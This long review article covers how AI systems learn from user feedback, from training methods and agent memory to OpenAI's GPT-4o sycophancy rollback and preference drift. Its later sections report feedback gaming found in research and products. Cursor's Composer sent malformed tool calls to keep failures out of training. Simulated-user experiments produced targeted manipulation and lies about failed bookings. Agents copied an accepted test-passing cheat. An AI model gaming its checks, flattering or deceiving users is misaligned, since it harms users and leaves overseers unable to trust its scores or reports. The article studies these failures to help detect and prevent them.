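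KTO and DPO also treat surprising feedback differently. If a user praises an answer that training has made very unlikely, the rating has almost no effect under KTO. At β(r − z₀) = −5, KTO's update is weighted about 38 times less than at the start of training. DPO's weight nearly doubles for a pair that the model ranks wrongly by the same margin. KTO's weighting protects against mistaken clicks, but it can also discard correct feedback on answers that are hard for the model to learn.

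In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. When KTO had only one rated answer per request, it won 63.1% of comparisons against a standard set of answers, while DPO won 60.0%, a gap within the margin of error. The ratings came from curated research datasets, so the tests don't show how well KTO works with careless clicks from users of a live product.

Training can also use people's replies to the model's answers. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), the model computes the probability of each word in its original answer twice, once normally and once with the user's reply added as a hint. Training makes a word more likely if the hint raised its probability and less likely if the hint lowered it. For example, if someone asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains, the words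 after "YES" become less likely.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on every benchmark, including a rise from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1.2 points on hard maths and coding questions. These results are more encouraging than the mixed ones Liu and colleagues got from training on complaints, especially since the conversations were with other companies' models rather than the ones being trained.

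### Writing feedback to memory

A developer can also save the feedback as text without changing the weights. The agent keeps this text as notes, searches them during later tasks and reads whatever it finds along with the request.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this with 97 simulated banking tasks. Another language model played a customer asking for help, and the agent had to find the right rule among about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, do that." It attempted every task four times. In one condition, it found out only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

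| Model | No memory | Success or failure only | Correct actions after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks it never solved without memory, compared with 5 when it learned only the outcome. But it was less consistent, solving a task again on the next attempt 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned only the outcome.

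The notes also worked when a different model used them. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0% with its own. Sonnet's success rate rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes.

These results show that an agent can reuse a lesson when the same problem returns, but they provide little evidence that the lessons helped with new problems. During the first round, the agent could draw on notes from most of the earlier tasks when it reached the later ones, yet its first attempts went no better than without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. The feedback was also always correct, and all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

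Memory is well suited to storing one person's preferences. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built PAHF, an agent that keeps separate notes for each user. If a request is ambiguous and the notes don't settle it, the agent asks before acting. When the user corrects a mistake, the agent adds a note or rewrites an old one.

The researchers simulated 40 people who asked a household robot for things like their favourite drink and 20 who asked an agent to choose a product. After a learning period, the agents faced new requests without feedback. Then the users' preferences changed, and the agents went through a second learning period and test.

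| Feedback saved | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Answers to questions | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

The household agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It still had an answer in its notes, so it saw no ambiguity and stopped asking. Corrections solve this because they don't depend on the agent noticing a problem.

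Liang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of feedback are critical. Their figures strongly support this for corrections, but adding questions raised test scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 points. Questions mainly helped by preventing mistakes early in the learning period, before the agent knew anything about the user.

### Weights and memory on the same tasks

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*. A small model worked through 1,800 AI research tasks, such as analysing experimental results, or 2,000 office tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet. It attempted each task once, and a simulated user then gave it one score and one comment.

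Two methods left the model's weights fixed. CASCADE retrieved earlier successes as examples, and EvoSkill wrote reusable instructions. A third, REINFORCE++, trained the weights on each attempt and its score.

Even with good feedback, a single attempt may not reveal a better way to do the task. In SRE, the researchers' own method, the model therefore makes seven more attempts in copies of the workspace after the user has moved on. A frozen copy of the original model turns the user's feedback into a marking scheme and grades the new attempts, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The table shows the average gain over the unchanged model during the task stream, and the score afterwards on 200 new tasks of the same kind.

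| Method | Research: gain in use | Research: new tasks | Office: gain in use | Office: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0 | 21.3 | 0 | 40.2 |
| EvoSkill (memory) | −1.1 | 26.9 | −6.5 | 40.9 |
| CASCADE (memory) | +2.5 | 24.9 | +0.9 | 45.6 |
| REINFORCE++ (weights) | +5.6 | 37.0 | −0.4 | 44.5 |
| SRE (weights) | +10.7 | 41.2 | +4.5 | 46.8 |

Changing the weights was clearly better for the research tasks. On new office tasks, SRE beat CASCADE by only 1.2 points, and REINFORCE++ did slightly worse than CASCADE. The weight updates left the model's average score on general tests almost unchanged.

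SRE also outperformed the unchanged model in a short test in which 80% of the feedback was misleading. This suggests that much of its benefit comes from the additional attempts and the model's own grading. That makes the method robust, but its results are therefore weak evidence of how much a model can learn from a single piece of feedback.

Model size may explain why memory worked poorly here but well in the banking tests. Tan and colleagues found that small models often failed to read the saved instructions, and struggled to follow them even when the software put them in the prompt. A more capable model can make better use of the same notes.

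### Choosing where to store a lesson

| | Change to the weights | Note in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About five hours for Composer | Available for the next task |
| Reach | Everyone who uses the new version | One user, or everyone who shares the store |
| Reversal | Restore an earlier version | Delete or edit the note |
| Inspection | Test the model's behaviour | Read the note and check whether the agent follows it |

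How many users a correction affects matters most when the correction is right for only one person, like the request for a vegan recipe. A note in that user's memory can apply to every later recipe without affecting anyone else. A weight update can spread a useful lesson to people who never gave feedback, but it will spread a mistaken or malicious rating in the same way. Weight updates could also be limited to one user, as Kongsilp keeps the main model frozen and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that could be specific to one user's device.

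Developers have no simple way to subtract the effect of a single rating from a model's weights. Restoring an older version removes the bad lesson, but also every good one learned since. A note stored in memory is easier to remove, but some systems merge notes or derive new ones from them. The memory system that Tablan and colleagues tested does both, so deleting a note could leave its lesson in other notes.

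Memory also adds to the text an agent must process. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that if an agent reads all its notes for every request, the total number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of updates. With 100 tokens per note and one request after each of 1,000 updates, the agent reads 100,000 tokens of notes for the last request and about 50 million across all requests. Retrieving only a few relevant notes avoids this, but *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns that stale and poor entries gradually crowd out useful ones unless the system also removes them.

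Leaving the weights fixed doesn't prevent forgetting either. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight update methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, quickly improved the model's answers to financial questions, but almost all the gain vanished when it moved on to biology. GEPA also learned recently changed Wikipedia facts best, but the model's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 out of 1.

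On those facts, the most successful weight update was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The model learned new facts without losing old ones, but these had clear, correct answers. When the researchers used GRPO to train a model to predict share prices from company reports, where the outcome is mostly noise, its predictions became less accurate for both past and future years.

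## How repeated updates drift from what people want

Companies that train a live model on feedback usually do so many times, so the effects of a small fault in the reward can add up over successive versions. The gradual drift from what people want is hard to notice because each version differs little from the last. The best-documented case was much faster: in April 2025, a single update made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

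### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, often combined many small changes that staff had first tested separately. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers, and their relative weights shape its behavior.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

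OpenAI says several changes probably combined to cause this. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from user feedback.

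Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and a few testers' impressions, and it released the update.

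The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call." It promised to let problems of behaviour or personality block a release even when user tests look good, to test for sycophancy, to take hands-on testing more seriously, and sometimes to let volunteers try a new version first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

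### How the weight on approval tips the balance

A simple example shows how an extra reward signal can change which answer wins. A candid answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, the total rewards are

candid: 1.0 + 0.2w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w.

The flattering answer wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.4, that is, when w is above about 0.57. When w is 0.5, the candid answer still wins, 1.10 to 1.05. When w is 0.6, it loses, 1.12 to 1.14.

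Two changes can each look safe but together make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Adding approval with a weight of 0.5 leaves the candid answer ahead, and so does cutting the weight on quality from 1 to 0.8, as long as either change is made alone. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.93 to 0.90, which a team that tested each change separately would miss.

Flattery can also become common before it wins, because the penalty for moving away from a reference model keeps the better-scoring answer from completely replacing the other. If the reference model gives the two answers equal chances and the penalty setting β is 0.1, the best policy flatters this often:

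| Weight on approval | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 55% |
| 1.0 | 95% |

A developer who checked only which answer had the higher reward would see no problem at a weight of 0.5, although flattery had risen from 2% to 38%.

### What later releases report

OpenAI directly penalized sycophancy when training its next major model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and included that score in the training reward, because changes to a system prompt have less effect than changes to training. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69% less common among free users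 and 75% less common among paying ones.

The results from real conversations are more convincing than those from a fixed test, because a model can learn to do well on the test. But the commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive* warns that penalising the sycophancy a company can detect may eventually teach a model to flatter in ways that users don't notice. Its author accepts that less blatant flattery was a large improvement in the short term. OpenAI's published figures don't show whether subtler flattery has increased, because they include no check by people looking for it.

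*Adam Newgas's Shortform* points out that when OpenAI launched a less sycophantic model, it received many complaints asking for the old one back. The launch also brought lower usage limits and, for some users, worse models, so the complaints don't show how many people missed the flattery. If some did, a company that trains on user satisfaction will face steady pressure to restore it.

A later safety report, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, introduced a test for a related harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot. The test was part of work that reduced poor responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. For the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated users in long conversations, because some problems appear only after many exchanges. The new model scored somewhat worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, though the difference could be due to chance. Tests with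 real users showed no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI said it would investigate why the results differed.

Sycophancy remains a problem across the industry. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three got worse, including the tendency to agree with users. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported that OpenAI was still trying harder to make ChatGPT contradict people when they are wrong.

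### Four causes of drift

A model can learn to flatter people when training pushes too hard on approval, which is an imperfect proxy for quality. Among a model's ordinary answers, the ones people like are often better. But training reinforces whatever raises approval, and the easiest gains may come from answers that people like for other reasons. This can happen even if the same people give feedback throughout and never change their minds.

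Drift can also come from a change in who gives feedback. Imagine a product with 1,000 raters. Among the half who prefer candour, 80% approve of candid answers and 40% of flattering ones. Among the other half, 50% approve of candid answers and 80% of flattering ones. Overall, 65% approve of candid answers and 60% of flattering ones. If 200 of the people who prefer candour then leave, and nobody changes their mind, approval falls to 61% for candid answers and rises to 65% for flattering ones.

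A deployed AI system may drive some people away. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that a system could influence who belongs to a group as well as what its members want. A group with less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give the system an incentive to reduce that variety.

People's preferences also change on their own. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On these six, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

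Some of this is probably noise, since it includes different answers within the same session. But models trained on different sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. For people whose answers and decision rules were both relatively unstable, a model trained on their own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. In three of four tests, its errors also increased with the number of questions since training.

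Other participants relied more and more on the one factor they considered most important. They may have settled on a clearer view, which a model should follow, or they may have been tired, in which case it should not. Giving recent answers more weight helps a model follow a real change but also makes it follow noise. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish real change from noise and that developers need to ask people for their reasons.

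When a user's preferences have really changed, corrections greatly reduce an agent's mistakes. Liang and colleagues, who built the agent that keeps notes on each user, proved this for a simplified setting in which nothing prompts the agent to ask questions. Its expected mistakes grow in proportion to the number of tasks if it gets no corrections, but with corrections it makes at most about one mistake per preference change. The proof assumes that each correction reveals the right action, and a thumbs-down doesn't do that.

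Finally, the system may change people's preferences. A news feed can make its readers angrier, and an assistant can persuade its user that a bad habit is fine. Feedback then improves because people have changed, not because the system serves them better.

Developers could separate these causes by saving old answers and later asking the same people to rate them again. If the ratings stay the same, those people's preferences probably haven't changed, and the fault is more likely to lie in the reward or in who gives feedback. If the ratings change, developers need to check for a similar change in a comparable group who did not use the system. Finding one would suggest that the system did not cause the change.

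### Which preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that there may be no neutral way to decide which preferences a system should serve when it can change them. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

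In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed function scores each action. Carroll and colleagues write the score as R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the situation, a is the action, s′ is the situation that follows, and θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the situation, so somebody has to decide which θ to use when scoring it.

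In another example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, influencing him scores higher by the third step, when the total reaches +100.

Most people would say that Bob's original preferences should count. But the same numbers could describe a man who dreads learning to swim and later loves it, and many people would then favour his later preferences. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so deciding which preferences are legitimate requires a judgement about what kind of influence is acceptable.

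Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up improvements that the system could bring |
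| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their preferences' natural course unchanged | May allow little except doing nothing |
| The person now, with no regard for the future | Misses long-term costs and limits what the system can do |
| One state of mind that the designers consider correct | Requires the designers to make a moral choice |
| Every state of mind the person could reach, all of which must be at least as well served as with no system | May allow nothing except doing nothing |

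Retraining on new feedback doesn't necessarily correct drift. If developers first collect a user's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, a system that serves those preferences will keep him one. When they ask him again, he will confirm that this is what he wants. Repeated updates can therefore preserve a bad change while the feedback looks consistent.

One response is to serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts this as a partial answer. It works when someone's beliefs are mistaken, such as when they underestimate the risks of their diet. But it gives no guidance when a fully informed person's values change or the person has adapted to an addictive or oppressive environment.

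Another response uses meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences should change. For example, someone might be willing to have their preferences changed by arguments but not by flattery. Carroll and colleagues agree that their model can't express this directly and that adding it might help. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) also proposes a test of reflective endorsement, based on whether the person later supports the whole course of events. This would protect someone who regrets what happened, but Bob would pass the test because, as a convinced conspiracy theorist, he would support the events that made him one. A limit he set in advance would protect him better, though it could also block changes he would have welcomed.

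Carroll and colleagues still see room for acceptable compromises. People manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a complete theory of how to do it, and AI systems might do the same. The paper's comparison also doesn't prove that no better standard exists. In practice, companies already choose a standard. OpenAI's written principles discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so the company could recognise that behaviour as a failure without settling the philosophical question. The question matters more when a system changes people slowly and they come to approve of the result.

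### Whether tired approvals train easier-to-approve systems

Repeated updates could also affect the people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which tired people approve requests quickly, training on those approvals leads agents to make requests that are easy to approve, and people become even less likely to review them carefully.

Imagine two plans for the same job, one detailed and accurate, the other smooth but oversimplified. Alert reviewers approve the detailed plan 90% of the time and the smooth one 60%. Tired reviewers approve the detailed plan 70% of the time and the smooth one 95%. If tired reviewers make more than about 55% of the decisions, the smooth plan earns more approval. If smooth plans also make reviewers less attentive, each update increases the smooth plan's advantage.

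The evidence for the loop is uneven.

| Link | What researchers or companies have observed |
|---|---|
| People become less careful | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, though these were different people from the early group |
| Developers train on approval | OpenAI has trained on ratings and Cursor on responses to edits, but it is unclear whether anyone rewards agents for approved prompts |
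| Training makes output easier to approve | OpenAI thinks ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but nobody has shown this for agents' plans |
| Easier output makes people less careful | Studies of chatbots suggest it, but nobody has tested it over repeated agent updates |

Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer sycophantic models and trust them more. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in which users rated conversations favourably even as their beliefs, values or actions moved away from reality. These findings make the third and fourth links plausible, but they come from chatbot conversations, not from people approving an agent's actions, and the complete loop remains a conjecture.

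Training on later results as well as approval might weaken this loop, because it would penalise oversimplified plans that win quick approval but then fail. The loop is most likely where approval has a large influence on training and failures are rare, delayed or hard to trace.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue. This could reveal an agent that adjusts to tired reviewers within a session. To test the effect of training, researchers could train one copy of a model on approvals from alert reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then have fresh reviewers look for errors in both copies' plans. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that developers should not train on approvals without checking them against an independent measure of how well people are reviewing.

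### What each safeguard would have caught

A fixed test of sycophancy would probably have caught the GPT-4o problem. OpenAI already knew about the risk, and its later work on GPT-5 shows that it could measure sycophancy. The tests it ran missed the problem because none was designed to find it. Fixed tests work best for failures developers have already thought of, and they become less reliable once developers train a model to do well on them.

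The penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model applies to good and bad changes alike, so a stricter penalty would have reduced the new flattery along with any real improvements. Freezing the reference is most useful against slow drift. In the earlier example with a weight of 0.6 on approval, if developers always train against the original reference, the model flatters 55% of the time however often they repeat the training. If they replace the reference with the newest version after each round, the share rises to 88% after 10 rounds and 98% after 20. At one update every five hours, 20 rounds would take just over four days.

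Delayed measures, such as whether users are still satisfied a month later, would have come too late to stop an update that OpenAI withdrew within days. They could have helped if OpenAI had used them in training from the start, because some people enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it. But Carroll and colleagues show that a longer horizon has both a benefit and a risk. It captures the long-term harm of clickbait, which gets attention at the expense of trust, but it also gives a system more time to change people and benefit from the change. Developers therefore need to measure later results, such as whether advice turned out to be correct, as well as later satisfaction.

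Expert testers gave the only warning that OpenAI reports from before the release. A rule that let them veto any update that felt slightly off would have stopped this one. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to know how many good releases such a rule would block. A less strict rule would delay a release only until someone had investigated the doubt. In this case, a few hours of asking the model for opinions on bad ideas might have been enough.

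OpenAI staged the release by first trying the update on a small number of users. More stages with the same measurements would have produced the same favourable results. A slower rollout would still have reduced the harm, because OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of full release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a release to 1% of them would have reached about 5 million people. A trial in which volunteers described their experience could have revealed more than clicks did, though volunteers may not be typical users.

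OpenAI has since adopted stricter stages for some internal uses. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. The company introduced these measures mainly because the model can carry out cyberattacks, but they could also give testers time to notice behavioural problems.

Rollback worked in April 2025 because the change was sudden and the previous version was still available. It didn't prevent the harm, and it couldn't undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice. Rollback is less useful against gradual drift. If each update makes flattery 2% more common, developers probably won't notice the change by comparing neighbouring versions, but flattery will be about 2.7 times as common after 50 updates. Developers can detect this by regularly comparing the current model with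 a much older one. If they find a problem, they have to decide how many updates to undo, and undoing an update also removes its improvements.

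## How a model learns to get good feedback for bad work

GPT-4o's flattery raised its score because many users liked it. A model can also raise its score by keeping its failures out of the data. Both are forms of feedback gaming, which means getting favourable feedback without the quality the feedback is supposed to measure. Cursor found two cases of the second kind while training Composer on users' responses.

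### Two failures at Cursor

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and if a call is malformed, nothing runs. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor originally discarded examples with malformed calls, and that Composer learned to send malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure earns −1. If the model succeeds with probability p, an attempt earns on average

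p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

A broken call scores 0 because the example never reaches training. Breaking the call therefore scores better on average than an honest attempt whenever p, the chance of success, is below one half. At a 30% chance of success, for instance, an honest attempt scores −0.4 on average.

Broken calls can become more common even though training never rewards them. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so when training makes failed attempts less likely, it makes the alternatives, which can include broken calls, more likely.

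This kind of gaming also makes the product look better as it gets worse. A model might face 600 easy tasks, where it succeeds 90% of the time, and 400 hard ones, where it succeeds 20% of the time. If it attempts them all, it completes 620. If it breaks the call on every hard task, it completes only 540, but its measured success rate rises from 62% to 90% because the broken calls are missing from the data.

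Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call then earns −1, so an attempt with any chance of success is better.

In the other failure, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for bad code when it asked a question instead of editing. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward, but it hasn't published the new formula.

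Questions are harder to deal with than broken calls, because some requests really are ambiguous. One solution would be to score a question by what follows it. If asking raises the chance of success from p to q and costs the user a small amount of trouble, c, then asking pays only when

(2q − 1) − c > 2p − 1, or q − p > c/2.

With c at 0.1, a question would have to raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

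Meta had the opposite problem with its character chatbots. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and reacted only to the later, concrete answer. A network trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. At both companies, the reward for asking a question was wrong because it left out the question's effect on the final result.

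### Training on simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how harmful feedback gaming could become. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
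|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to act on a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Someone asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of their sight | Apparent success | To say the booking had worked, ignore the error or talk them out of booking |
| Someone is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | The rest of the conversation, if they tried it and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
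| Someone asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model on these with KTO, the method for single ratings, and used the new version in the next round. The original model had behaved well in nearly all the conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

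Not everyone who asks about a harmful urge wants encouragement, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of users rewarded it and the rest preferred sound advice. The model saw notes about each user, which suggested that the 2% were gullible. It learned to encourage harmful urges in those users while advising everyone else properly.

A simple calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users are gullible, and encouragement scores 9 with them and 2 with others, while sound advice scores 4 and 8. Sound advice for everyone averages 7.92, and encouragement for everyone averages 2.14. Encouraging only the gullible users and giving everyone else sound advice averages 8.02. A company that looked only at the average would see a slight improvement.

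In another test, half the users rewarded encouragement, and the notes distinguished them from the rest only by favourite colour. The model learned to encourage the users who liked red, and learned this faster than when the notes described them as gullible. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model had to use their later replies to tell them apart. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded encouragement and 20% of conversations with the others.

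Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the problem. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users were affected, any difference disappeared. These tests don't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to stop the model from encouraging harmful urges, though they improved its scores on the public tests. The safety examples came from other conversations, so they didn't change which replies earned high ratings in the conversations about harmful urges.

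The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the conversations about urges and politics, GPT-4o-mini detected most of the harm, but the trained model still became harmful by learning from borderline replies that passed the filter.

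In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about the result, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge let much of this steering through, even though it could see the failed tool call and had been instructed to treat hiding an error from the user as deception.

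Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped a reviewer much either. When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before answering, the notes almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products. The booking tool failed every time, and users who took up a risky habit enjoyed it. The training also had no competing reward for honesty or accuracy, whereas a commercial system might have one that restrains the model. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the setup are unrealistic but argue that the danger requires only a few users who reward harm.

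### What happened with real users

Repeating that experiment on real people would be hard to justify, but Meta has tested a milder version of the idea. Users of its assistant can give a reply a heart, and about 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict hearts and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. They gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version answered at least a million real prompts.

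| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | n/a | −4% | −16% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to someone who was still talking. It received 28% more hearts, but hearts are so rare that this meant 28 more per 100,000 replies, while about 2,100 more per 100,000 contained a goodbye.

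Han and colleagues saw no gaming in the version with a weight of 0.1. But that version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline and, like the other version, asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

Hearts had looked like a good signal before training because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week. But that correlation came from a model that hadn't been trained to seek hearts. It doesn't show that users would come back if the model got hearts by saying goodbye.

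These results are much less alarming than those with simulated users. The training made the assistant cheerful and too quick to leave, and Han and colleagues don't mention deception in their published results. However, they looked for changes mainly by reading examples and measuring tone, which could easily miss behaviour aimed at 2% of users.

### Copying a cheat without retraining

At Cursor and Meta, feedback changed the model's weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that had fixed weights and could see how the system had judged their teammates' work.

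Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or stop and report the fault. An agent could also cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected. Agents on a team could open a record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, software marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't.

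| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

All these agents used the same OpenAI model, but the figures come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences show that acceptance strongly encourages copying and that rejection only partly prevents it. When software did the marking, most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected.

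Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. One is that the model takes the acceptance of a teammate's cheat as permission to cheat. The other is that the record shows the model how to pass the faulty test. Every correct solution failed that test, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed, however it was labeled.

Agents could infer permission to cheat from a single sentence. When agents working alone read only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

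The effect could outlast the original problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation with an empty record, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively, so little of the effect carried over through the notes.

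A warning from an honest teammate worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. Among warned agents, 20% copied an unlabelled cheat and 82% copied one marked as accepted. Models also differed greatly, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

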